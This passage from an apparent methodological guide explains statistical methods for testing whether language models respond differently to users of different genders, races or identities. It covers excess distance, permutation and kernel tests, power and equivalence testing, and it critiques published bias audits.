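$$\bar{d}_{AB} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d(a_i, b_j) \qquad\qquad \bar{d}_{AA} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(a_i, a_j)$$

The formula for $\bar{d}_{BB}$ is the same with $b$ in place of $a$. The excess distance is

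$$\text{excess} = \bar{d}_{AB} - \frac{\bar{d}_{AA} + \bar{d}_{BB}}{2}$$

Suppose the average distance is 0.12 among the woman's responses, 0.16 among the man's, and 0.18 between hers and his. The two within-variant distances average 0.14, so the excess of the between-variant distance is 0.04. A study that reported only the 0.18 would attribute 4.5 times as much difference to gender.

The within-variant average must leave out the distance from each response to itself, which is always zero. With ten responses per variant, including these zeros would lower the average from 0.14 to 0.126 and raise the excess from 0.04 to 0.054. Without the zeros, the excess can be slightly negative by chance, which means the study found no sign of a difference.

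Both variants need repeated responses. If we subtracted only the woman's within-variant distance, the excess would be 0.06, and if we subtracted only the man's, it would be 0.02. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that using only one variant's distance can hide a large effect. Suppose a model prescribes an opioid to one patient with probability 0.5 and to another with probability 0.9. Two runs for the first patient disagree half the time, and a run for the first patient disagrees with a run for the second equally often. Subtracting only the first patient's rate therefore gives an excess of zero, as if the model treated both patients the same. But two runs for the second patient disagree only 18 percent of the time, so the average within-variant rate is 0.34 and the excess is 0.16.

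### What the excess distance detects

That 0.16 is the square of 0.4, the difference between the two probabilities. Bellibatlu and colleagues prove that this holds for any yes-or-no decision, and something similar is true of cosine distance. Scale every embedding to length 1, so that the cosine distance is $1 - u \cdot v$, and let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the mean embeddings for the two variants. Because separate responses are independent, the expected dot product of two of them is the dot product of their means:

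- The expected between-variant distance is $1 - \mu_A \cdot \mu_B$.
- The expected within-variant distances are $1 - \|\mu_A\|^2$ and $1 - \|\mu_B\|^2$.

Subtracting the average of the last two from the first gives

$$\frac{\|\mu_A\|^2 + \|\mu_B\|^2}{2} - \mu_A \cdot \mu_B = \frac{1}{2}\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2$$

The expected excess is half the squared distance between the two means, so an excess of 0.04 corresponds to means that are √0.08, or about 0.28, apart.

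Because the difference in how often each response appears is squared, a small difference produces an excess close to zero. Suppose the man always receives the same advice, and the woman receives it nine times out of ten and different advice otherwise. If the cosine distance between the two pieces of advice is 0.5, the excess is 0.1² × 0.5, or 0.005.

The formula also shows what the excess distance misses, which is any change that leaves the mean embedding where it is. In this invented example, the embeddings have two numbers:

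| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | (0.8, 0.6) or (0.8, −0.6), equally often | (1, 0) 80 percent of the time, (0, 1) and (0, −1) 10 percent each |
| Mean embedding | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0) |
| Within-variant distance | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The woman's advice always differs somewhat from the standard advice, which is at (1, 0). The man usually gets the standard advice, but one time in five he gets unrelated advice. The between-variant distance is also 0.36, so the excess is 0.

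If one variant's responses are more scattered around the same direction, its mean embedding is shorter and the excess rises only slightly. For instance, with mean embeddings of length 0.98 and 0.90 in the same direction, the within-variant distances are 0.04 and 0.19, but the excess is 0.003. Reporting the two within-variant distances separately shows this difference in scatter.

Energy distance detects both kinds. It uses the straight-line distance between embeddings:

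$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|a - b\| - \mathbb{E}\|a - a'\| - \mathbb{E}\|b - b'\|$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are independent responses to variant A, and $b$ and $b'$ are independent responses to variant B. The result is zero only if the embeddings have the same distribution under both variants. For the example in the table, it is 2 × 0.774 − 0.600 − 0.493, or about 0.46. If the embeddings have length 1, we can compute the result by doubling each cosine distance and taking the square root, then calculating the excess as before and doubling it.

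### How much of Tan and Lee's spread could be chance

Tan and Lee sent each prompt once, at temperature 0, so they had no repeated responses from which to estimate the noise. For a rough estimate, suppose the distances have a standard deviation of 0.15 after removing the effect of the scenario, which all combinations of identities share, and the effect of the combination itself. A combination's average over 100 scenarios would then vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.15/√100, or 0.015. The spreads that Tan and Lee interpret as implicit bias range from 0.0097 to 0.0231, so a model that treated all identities alike could produce a spread in this range.

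They calculated those spreads separately for scenarios with equal and unequal power, with only 50 scenarios in each half. This raises the chance figure to 0.15/√50, or 0.021, and eight of the ten published spreads are below that. The assumed 0.15 is therefore probably too high for some models, because chance variation is part of the spread. For GPT-4o mini, a value of about 0.07 would account for the whole spread. Estimating the real value requires the distances for individual scenarios, and repeated responses to the same prompt would show how much of that value is sampling noise.

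Chance affects the rankings too. If nine combinations had the same true average, the highest and lowest measured averages would typically differ by about three standard deviations, or 0.045 with the first assumption. Agreement between models is stronger evidence. An able-bodied Blake gave the smallest distance in all five models. If the order of the three disability labels were random in each model, the probability that the same label would give the smallest distance in all five would be 1 in 81.

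### More prompts or more responses

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, separates several sources of variation: the random choice of tokens, the wording of the prompt, the model, and changes to the model over time. Repeating a prompt averages out only the variation from the random choice of tokens. Researchers can alternate between the variants, instead of sending all of the woman's prompts first, to keep changes over time from looking like an effect of identity.

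Differences between models are systematic and can be much larger than differences between identities. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 50 clinician-written cases to 14 models. The models gave the White male patient the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the model and its settings. No difference between patients remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Pooling the models would have combined these very different rates, so it is better to report each model separately.

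The effect of identity can also depend on how the prompt is worded. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice in India, tests whether different wordings of a question rank demographic groups in the same order. For each setting, the researchers took the lowest rank correlation between any two wordings. In English, these minimums averaged about 0.60 for the most stable models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They were near zero or negative for DeepSeek V3.2 and Sarvam 105B, so a conclusion drawn from one wording could be reversed by another.

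For a score such as the recommended salary, we can calculate what more prompts and more responses each contribute. Let $\sigma_P$ be the standard deviation of the true gap between the woman and the man across prompts, and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation, due to sampling, of the difference between one response to her and one to him. With $Q$ prompts and $n$ responses to each variant, the variance of the average gap is

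$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{Qn}$$

Suppose $\sigma_P$ is $2,000 and $\sigma_R$ is $4,000, and the budget allows 1,000 responses per variant. The standard error is the square root of the variance:

| Prompts | Responses to each variant | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | $645 |
| 100 | 10 | $237 |
| 500 | 2 | $155 |

With ten prompts, even unlimited responses would reduce the standard error only to $632, because the first term doesn't depend on $n$. The same reasoning applies to distances, except that each variant needs at least two responses to yield a within-variant distance. Adding responses is better than adding prompts only when a researcher is asking about one particular prompt or wants to know which prompts show an effect.

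Bellibatlu and colleagues found in their own work that estimates from few prompts can be unreliable. Their first pass, with four cases, gave an average disagreement rate of 13.6 percent, compared with 8.7 percent for 16 cases, and the ranking of the six decisions was also different. Ten runs of a case give 45 pairs of responses to compare, but all 45 are about the same patient.

### FairPair: comparing responses about the same person

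Sampling repeated responses doesn't remove the effect of names on the distance. In *FairPair*, Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024) address both problems. They had models continue sentences such as "John is a man working as a doctor" and the same sentence about Jane, a woman. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite John's continuations to be about Jane, and compared these with the continuations originally written about Jane. Because every text in the comparison is about Jane, the name and pronouns no longer create a distance.

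The FairPair score divides the squared between-variant distance by the product of the two within-variant distances:

$$F = \frac{\bar{d}_{AB}^{\,2}}{\bar{d}_{AA}\,\bar{d}_{BB}}$$

A value near 1 means sampling noise could explain the difference. In the earlier example, the distances of 0.12, 0.16 and 0.18 give 0.0324/0.0192, or 1.69.

Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues tested six long-superseded models, with 100 samples per prompt. They measured distance as one minus the share of words that two texts have in common. The scores ranged from 1.00 for GPT-2 to 1.04 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For InstructGPT, the within-variant distances were 0.787 for John and 0.813 for Jane, and the between-variant distance was 0.814. The between-variant distance is only 0.001 above Jane's within-variant distance, but 0.014 above the average for John and Jane. The continuations that began with John contained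 more about professional skills, finance and technology, and those that began with Jane contained more about family, hobbies and personality.

Xu and colleagues object that FairPair is highly sensitive to random variation. The score accounts for this variation, but it needs many samples to do so reliably. The distances took roughly 100 to 300 samples to stabilize, far more than most studies of long responses collect.

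The rewriting can introduce errors too. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues discarded rewrites that still mentioned John or changed too many words. But in one of their examples, "you forget something" became "you don't forget something", a change small enough to pass both checks. Only John's continuations go through the rewriting model, so any stylistic changes it makes also add to the between-variant distance. Passing Jane's continuations through the same model, with an instruction to change nothing of substance, would make the comparison fairer.

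### Coupled sampling: giving both variants the same random draws

Part of the noise arises because the woman's response and the man's are generated with different random numbers. Coupled sampling uses the same numbers for both. Suppose the software picks the first priority by drawing a number between 0 and 1. For the woman, salary covers the range up to 0.5, flexible hours the range from 0.5 to 0.9, and equity the rest. For the man, salary covers the same range, but flexible hours stop at 0.6 and equity covers the rest. With separate draws, the two users see different priorities 67 percent of the time. With a shared draw, they see different priorities only when the number falls between 0.6 and 0.9, which happens 30 percent of the time. If the probabilities were the same for both users, a shared draw would always give them the same priority.

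Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, developed the method to compare models on the same prompts. The variance formula behind it also applies to two prompt variants. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are scores such as recommended salaries, then

$$\text{Var}_{\text{separate}}(R_A - R_B) = \text{Var}_{\text{coupled}}(R_A - R_B) + 2\,\text{Cov}(R_A, R_B)$$

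The covariance is calculated under shared draws. If it is positive, meaning that draws producing a high salary for the woman also tend to produce one for the man, coupling reduces the noise without changing the average gap. With coupling, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75 percent fewer samples to reach the same conclusions about models. A 75 percent saving in the salary example would cut the sampling variance to a quarter, but would lower the standard error for 100 prompts only from $237 to $210, because coupling doesn't reduce the differences between prompts.

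*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to demographic attributes. The researchers had two small models write fictional census records, changed a person's sex or race, and regenerated the rest of each record with the same random draws. They could then compare income, education and occupation between the two versions.

Coupling requires a seed, the number from which software generates its random draws. Young and Matthews paired responses by seed, but the provider they used for Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't accept one, and the seed had no effect on another model. They checked that seeds worked by testing whether responses with the same seed agreed more often than responses with different seeds. Even when seeds work, rounding can disturb the pairing. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding matters most for tokens with probabilities between 0.2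 and 0.8. Researchers who run models on their own hardware can avoid this problem with a deterministic mode that accepts a seed for each request. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this mode slows the software by about 34 percent on average.

Coupling suits scores better than distances between texts. Once two responses differ by a word, the same random number applies to different contexts, and the responses can drift apart much as they would with separate draws. The distance between coupled responses also depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens, so we can't subtract within-variant distances from it as if the draws had been separate. Corvelo Benz and colleagues similarly found that when a judge model chooses the better of two responses, coupled and separate draws can rank three or more models differently,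 even with unlimited samples.

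## Testing whether a difference exceeds sampling noise

If an identity cue has no effect, the excess distance is zero on average, but in any one study it will come out a little above or below zero. With ten responses to the woman and ten to the man, an excess of 0.04 could reflect a real difference or chance. A significance test estimates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce an excess at least that large. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

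### The permutation test, step by step

If the cue has no effect, the labels "woman" and "man" on the 20 responses are arbitrary, and any other way of handing them out was equally likely. A permutation test tries many of these other ways. Rauba and colleagues set it out like this:

1. Draw $k$ responses to each variant and call one variant the baseline.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of baseline responses. Separately, compute the similarity of every baseline response to every response to the other variant. With ten responses each, this gives one set of 45 scores and another of 100.
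3. Measure how much the two sets of scores differ. This number is the effect size, $\omega$.
4. Put all $2k$ responses in one pool and pick $k$ of them at random as the new "baseline".
5. Recompute both sets of scores and the effect size for this shuffled division. The embeddings stay the same, so neither the model nor the encoder has to run again.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 $B$ times and count the shuffles with an effect size at least as large as the original one.
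7. Calculate the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{count}}{1 + B}$$

If 29 of 999 shuffles produce an effect at least as large as the original, p is (29 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.03. Adding 1 to each number includes the original grouping as one of the possibilities, so p is never zero.

For step 3, Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It treats the two sets of scores as probability distributions $P_0$ and $P_1$ and measures how far each is from their average $M$:

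$$\omega = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P_0 \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(P_1 \,\|\, M), \qquad D(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{M(x)}$$

Step 4 needs to shuffle the responses, not the similarity scores. Suppose one baseline response is unlike all the others. It lowers 9 of the 45 scores in the first set, or 20 percent, but only 10 of the 100 in the second. That gap is due to chance, and shuffling the responses reproduces gaps like it, because the odd response keeps its low scores whichever group it is put in. Shuffling the 145 scores would instead spread the 19 low ones about evenly, making up about 13 percent of each set. The shuffled gaps would then be smaller than the gaps that chance produces, and the p-value would be too low.

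In *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024) permuted the two sets of scores, assuming that the scores were interchangeable. This was a flaw because scores that share a response are correlated. The 2025 version shuffles the responses instead.

### Three responses per variant are too few

There are only 20 ways to divide six responses into two labeled groups of three. Suppose the separation is perfect, with responses to the same user 0.1 apart and responses to different users 0.3 apart. The excess distance is then 0.2, and every division that mixes the two users gives about −0.02. But two of the 20 divisions give 0.2, the original and the one that swaps the users' labels. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, which is the lowest this test can give with three responses per user.

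| Responses per variant | Possible divisions | Lowest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00016 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

These floors apply to symmetric statistics such as the excess distance, which stays the same when we swap the labels. The effect size that Rauba and colleagues use is not symmetric, because it includes the similarities within the baseline but not those within the other variant. Its floor with three responses is 0.05, but the p-value can depend on which variant is the baseline. This dependence is acceptable when we compare an edited prompt with its original. When we compare variants for a woman and a man, neither is a natural baseline, so a symmetric statistic is better.

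The number of shuffles sets a floor too. With 999 shuffles, p can't be lower than 0.001.

### Why the effect size is above zero when nothing has changed

Suppose a model puts salary first in half of its responses, regardless of who asks. If we collect ten responses for the woman and ten for the man, the two shares will differ by 18 percentage points on average, although the true difference is zero. Any measure that can't be negative, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence, will also average above zero, because two random samples almost never match exactly and no negative values offset the positive ones. The raw number is therefore hard to interpret until we compare it with the effect sizes from the shuffles.

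The persona experiment by Rauba and colleagues shows how large this background can be. They asked a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". Of the eight roles they tested, they expected only the four non-medical ones to change the responses. The table shows some of the effect sizes, with † for p below 0.05. Ada-002 is the OpenAI encoder they used for most experiments, and Jasper and Kalm are two of the three others they tried.

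| Role | GPT-4, ada-002 | GPT-3.5, ada-002 | GPT-3.5, Jasper | GPT-3.5, Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.07† | 0.03† |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03† | 0.02† |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.05† | 0.02† |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09† | 0.05† |
| Comedian | 0.32† | 0.24 | 0.36† | 0.23† |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26† | 0.04† | 0.05† |
| Conference reviewer | 0.28† | 0.28† | 0.14† | 0.13† |
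| Child | 0.27 | 0.33† | 0.48† | 0.35† |

With ada-002, the medical roles had effect sizes around 0.2, but none were significant in either model. Someone who saw only the 0.22 for "doctor" might have thought that the role changed the responses substantially. With Jasper and Kalm, the effect sizes for the medical roles were much smaller, at 0.02 to 0.09, but all were significant. They were also significant with Stella, the third alternative encoder. Effect sizes are therefore comparable only when they come from the same encoder and the same number of responses.

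Rauba and colleagues stress that "child" and "comedian" have the largest effects with all three alternative encoders. However, the result for the medical roles reverses when the encoder changes, and also when the statistic changes. All eight roles were significant when they repeated the experiment with energy distance, which the formula in section 5 defines on the embeddings themselves, compared with only two under the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The most likely explanation is that "Act as a doctor" does change the responses a little, but the original combination of encoder and statistic was too weak to detect the change.

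They also ran seven smaller models, now long superseded, and concluded that these are less robust because medical roles sometimes changed their responses. Of 28 tests with medical roles such as "nurse", 7 were significant, compared with 6 of 28 with other roles such as "comedian". Because these rates are so similar, the changes may reflect noisy responses as much as a real sensitivity to medical roles.

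A better way to report an effect size is to subtract the average of the shuffled results from the real result, then divide by the standard deviation of the shuffled results. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) does this to test a different question, whether models make simulated people too similar to the average of their demographic group. It shuffles the group labels 10,000 times and finds that, for five of its seven models, the real result is at least 4.67 standard deviations above the shuffled average.

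### FiSCo's t-test

Xu and colleagues test for a difference without shuffling. They take FiSCo's similarity score for every pair of responses, which is by default the share of claims that the other response supports, and compare the between-group scores with the within-group scores using Welch's t-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar{S}_{\text{between}} - \bar{S}_{\text{within}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma_1^2}{N_1} + \dfrac{\sigma_2^2}{N_2}}}$$

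Here $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of the two sets of scores, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of pairs. With ten responses per group, there are 100 pairs between the groups and 90 within them. If p is below 0.05, FiSCo classifies the model as biased on that question.

The formula for p assumes 190 independent observations, but the 190 scores come from only 20 responses, each of which is part of 19 pairs. It isn't obvious which way this distorts the result. An unusual response lowers 10 of the 100 between-group scores and 9 of the 90 within-group scores, so both averages fall by about the same amount and the difference between them barely changes, but other patterns don't cancel out. Running the test on groups that don't differ is the only way to find its false positive rate.

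Xu and colleagues tried this in the evaluation from section 1, which used each method to classify whether two sets of ten responses were for the same persona. For each question, GPT-4o generated two sets for one persona and a third for another.

| Attribute | Same persona, classified correctly | Different persona, classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63% | 76% |
| Age | 67% | 75% |
| Race | 66% | 75% |

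FiSCo therefore found a difference in 33 to 37 percent of the pairs of sets that had the same persona. Xu and colleagues set the significance level at 0.05 when they define the test and give no other level for this evaluation. If that level also applied here, false alarms were about seven times as common as they should have been. Sample size can't explain the gap. The main text describes 82 questions and an appendix describes 30 cases, but even with 30 comparisons, a valid test would raise one or two false alarms, not ten or eleven.

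The paper doesn't explain the false alarms. The overlapping pairs may be one cause, though the cancellation above suggests that they may not be the only one. The responses within a set may also not have been independent. If GPT-4o wrote all ten in one go, for instance, they would resemble one another more than they resemble a second set for the same persona, and any test would find a difference.

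The detection rate of about 75 percent is also modest, because the differences should have been large. The personas in the career planning example differed in age and experience as well as gender, so the advice they received should differ a great deal. FiSCo would probably miss more than a quarter of the differences if users differed only in gender. On the gender questions, the simple cosine score was more accurate overall than FiSCo, at 0.73 against 0.70.

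#### The model rankings

Xu and colleagues then applied FiSCo to nine models. These are the percentages of questions on which it found a significant difference:

| Model | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13 | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13 | 20 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22 | 17 | 10 |
| Jurassic | 17 | 26 | 19 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 15 | 26 | 21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 13 | 33 |
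| Llama 3 8B | 19 | 32 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B | 21 | 28 | 37 |

None of these rates is clearly above the 33 to 37 percent that FiSCo reported for identical personas, so on that evidence alone, every flagged question could be a false alarm. The false-alarm rate must have been lower than that for at least some models here, because it can't exceed the total rate, which was only 5 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet on gender. The false-alarm rate evidently depends on the responses, so a model could rank as more biased just because its responses trigger more false alarms.

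The models also ran at temperature 0 for these rankings, so responses within a group differed mainly because the prompts contained different names or ages. The within-group scores therefore reflect variation between prompts, such as those naming Emily and Lakisha, rather than ordinary sampling noise.

Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally less biased, and recommend the Claude family in particular. Llama 3 70B had a lower rate than Llama 3 8B for gender but higher rates for age and race. GPT-4o also had higher rates than GPT-3.5 Turbo for age and race. With 82 questions, a rate of 13 percent has a standard error of about 4 points, so many of these gaps could be due to chance.

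Researchers can easily repair the test by shuffling the 20 responses and recomputing the two averages. The 190 similarity scores already exist, so this requires no further claim checking. Researchers should also measure the false-alarm rate on their own data. To do this, they can collect 20 responses to one variant, split them at random into two groups of ten and run the test. Over many prompts, about 5 percent of the results should be significant. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), an audit of how models judge people with several identities at once, does a similar check by running its test on 500 synthetic datasets per setting. These datasets keep one model's real noise and group sizes but contain none of the effect being tested. With 500 datasets, the measured rate is accurate to about 2 percentage points.

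### Kernel tests

A permutation test works with any statistic, so the next choice is which statistic to shuffle. A widely used one is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a kernel, a function $k$ that scores how similar two responses are, and compares the similarity within each variant with the similarity between them:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a, a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b, b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a, b)]$$

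The letters mean the same as in the formula for energy distance. If the kernel is the dot product of unit-length embeddings, MMD² is twice the excess distance, so it also misses differences that leave the mean embedding unchanged.

Other kernels detect them. Liu and Gandy (2026) explain in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that with a "characteristic" kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The dot product is not characteristic, but the Gaussian kernel is:

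$$k(u, v) = e^{-\|u - v\|^2 / 2s^2}$$

The width $s$ controls how quickly the similarity falls as two embeddings move apart. In section 5's example, the woman's and the man's responses had the same mean embedding, and the excess distance was 0. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the average similarity is 0.743 among her responses, 0.780 among his, and 0.742 between her responses and his. MMD² is then 0.743 + 0.780 − 2 × 0.742 = 0.039.

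The kernel also determines how many responses the test needs. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used MMD to check whether companies that host open-weight models had altered them, for example by storing the weights at lower precision. Their best kernel counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4 percent of the time, but it detected the mildest change in precision much less often. In a real audit, it flagged 11 of 31 services, at a cost of less than a dollar per service.

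Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel that scores 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others. In theory, it can detect any difference, given enough responses. But a small sample may contain no identical texts, in which case it detects nothing. Their preferred kernel can't detect every difference, but it did far better with few responses. That kernel would be a poor choice for comparing advice, because it counts a reworded sentence as a different one. A Gaussian kernel on embeddings is closer to what we want, although it has all the weaknesses of the encoder.

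### Pooling the evidence from many prompts

If a model responds slightly differently to women and men on every prompt, the difference may not be significant on any single prompt, but a pooled test can still detect it. We average the excess distance over all prompts, then shuffle the labels within each prompt and recompute the average. We don't shuffle across prompts because answers about a salary differ from answers about a rash regardless of who asks.

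Pooling prompts also lowers the smallest p-value the test can give. With two responses per variant, a prompt's four responses can be divided between the two variants in six ways, or three if mirror images count as one. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/3 with one prompt, 1/27 (0.037) with three, and about 0.00002 with ten.

*Don't Change My View* (2025) applies a test of this kind, called Prompt Detective, to check whether someone has changed a chatbot's hidden instructions to give it an ideological slant. The test shuffles within each prompt, but its statistic is the cosine similarity between the two groups' mean embeddings. If an identity cue moved responses in opposite directions on different prompts, the shifts could cancel out in those means. Averaging the excess distances avoids this because each distance measures the size of a shift regardless of its direction.

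A significant pooled result shows that the identity cue changed the responses to at least one prompt. It doesn't show which prompts were affected, or that the cue would change responses to prompts outside the study.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Finding which prompts have an effect requires testing each one separately, and some may appear significant by chance. If no prompt has an effect, the probability of at least one false positive in $m$ independent tests at the 5 percent level is $1 - 0.95^m$, which is 64 percent for 20 tests.

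Rauba and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction as a default, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Their persona experiment tested eight roles on nine models, and 18 of the 72 tests had a p-value below 0.05, compared with about four expected by chance. The corrected level is 0.05/72, or about 0.0007. Only two results, both for the comedian role, had p-values below 0.001, so at most two could pass. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that roles matter in general, but very little about which roles affect which models.

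Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first one above its limit. Suppose three tests give 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. Bonferroni requires p to be at most 0.017, so only the first is significant. Holm's limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three are significant.

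Studies differ in what they count as one family of tests. *Alignment by Stereotyping* corrects for all 42 combinations of seven models and six attributes, and the results for its five strongest models remain significant. FiSCo's rankings use an uncorrected significance threshold of 0.05 for each question. At that threshold, a valid test would flag about 5 percent of the questions even if a model treated everyone alike, and this is about the rate for Claude 3 Sonnet on gender.

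### How many responses a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. It depends on the size of the difference, the number of responses and the significance level. Suppose a model mentions childcare in 50 percent of its responses to the woman and 30 percent of those to the man. A standard approximation for the number of responses per variant is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \,\left[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

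Here $\alpha$ is the significance level, $1-\beta$ is the desired power, and each $z$ is the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution. For a level of 0.05 and a power of 80 percent, the formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.46/0.04, or about 90 responses per variant. With only ten, the power is around 15 percent, so the study would miss this large difference about six times out of seven. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number of responses needed.

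Correcting for many comparisons further raises the number of responses needed. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 prompts, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 3.48, and each variant needs about 215 responses per prompt. For most budgets, it makes more sense to run one pooled test first and treat the results for single prompts as leads to follow up.

Prompt length also matters. When Rauba and colleagues varied it from 100 to 900 tokens, five of the eight roles had a significant effect at 200 tokens and none did at 800 or 900. The effect of an identity cue may be harder to detect in a long prompt, either because the cue has less influence there or because the responses vary more.

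The formula works for shares and averages but not directly for distances between texts. For distances, researchers can estimate a test's power by planting a difference. They split the responses to one variant into two groups, edit a known fraction of one group, and count how often the test detects the edit. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a study of demographic bias in model decisions, similarly planted effects of various sizes. It reliably recovered effects of 0.25 and above, but not the smaller ones that researchers disagree about.

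### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "the same"

With a power of 15 percent, a non-significant result is likely whether or not the model treats women and men differently. Some studies make this clear. *Who is feared and who is protected?* collected 900 texts about migrants in five languages, half about men and half about women. None of its seven main comparisons was significant after Holm's correction. It also found no significant difference in length, but added that this "is not an equivalence test".

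An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test then starts from the assumption that the real difference is at least that large, and needs evidence to reject it. In the notation of Liu and Gandy, with $D$ for the difference and $\theta$ for the margin:

$$H_0: D \ge \theta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: D < \theta$$

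For a gap that can be positive or negative, such as a gap in salaries, the usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the gap is above $-\theta$, and the other tests whether it is below $\theta$. If both are significant at 0.05, the researcher can conclude that the gap is within the margin. This is equivalent to checking that the gap's 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within that margin.

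Suppose the man's recommended salary is $300 higher on average, and the equivalence margin is $1,000. In section 5's example, 100 prompts with ten responses per variant gave a standard error of $237. The 90 percent interval is 300 ± 1.645 × 237, or −$90 to $690, which is within the margin, so the salaries count as equivalent. With ten prompts and 100 responses per variant, the standard error was $645, and the interval runs from −$761 to $1,361. The gap is not significant in either case, but only the first study rules out a gap as large as the margin. As *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, TOST turns a claim of equivalence into a requirement on the sample size.

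A difference can also be statistically significant and still lie within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) gave models logic puzzles in English and Korean and chose a margin of 10 percentage points. All 12 models that it tested for equivalence passed, although four of them scored significantly differently in the two languages, by at most 4.8 points.

Equivalence is often established in one setting but not in another. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* found no significant difference in any of its 36 planned comparisons after correction. It relies instead on equivalence bounds, which exclude a penalty of the disputed size only in hiring. In lending and triage, the smallest penalties it could exclude were 0.132 and 0.232 rank positions, both above its margin.

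Equivalence is harder to test for distances between responses. Shuffling the labels simulates data with no difference, but an equivalence test requires simulating data with a difference exactly at the margin. Liu and Gandy propose two tests based on MMD. One uses a normal approximation and can declare equivalence too often when the sample or the margin is small. The other resamples the observed responses and controls its error rate in small samples, but has less power.

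Researchers still have to choose the margin, and an MMD of 0.05, like a cosine of 0.9, has no fixed meaning. Liu and Gandy suggest calculating the margin from the desired power. In a fairness study, this would make the margin widest when the sample is smallest. A margin based on what users would notice or lose is easier to defend, and for salaries we can state it in dollars.

Very large samples create the opposite problem, because an ordinary test will find almost any difference significant. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a small Llama model whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then asked the same about "R.A. Fisher". With 168,700 responses to each version, the share of "yes" rose from 0.870 to 0.948, and the p-value was close to zero. One caption in the paper words the second question as "Was he a great man?", so the dots may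 not have been the only change. Either way, few readers would consider the two questions different. If a study of this size replaced "woman" with "man" and found a significant difference, that result alone would not show that gender was the reason.

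## Separating the effect of identity from the effect of wording

Replacing "woman" with "man" in a prompt changes the user's gender, but it also changes the wording, and models react to wording changes that have nothing to do with identity. The two spellings of "RA Fisher", for example, led to different responses. A significance test can show that the responses to two prompts differ by more than sampling noise, but not how much of that difference is due to gender.

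In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) borrow the language of causal inference to describe every identity edit as a "compound treatment", which combines the attribute with the words that express it. For example, a prompt can convey that a patient is male with a pronoun, a name or a line on a form, and each brings its own grammar and associations. As a paraphrase control, they reword the prompt without changing the identity or the meaning, and test whether the identity edit changes the answers more than the rewording does.

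### Swapping the patient's gender or rewording a sentence

Yang and colleagues took 919 multiple-choice diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and left out those where gender matters clinically. In one version of each question, they swapped every gendered term. In another, GPT-5.2 paraphrased a randomly chosen sentence, changing about the same share of the tokens as the swap did. Two smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 answered all the versions.

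| Model | Answers changed by the gender swap | Answers changed by the paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
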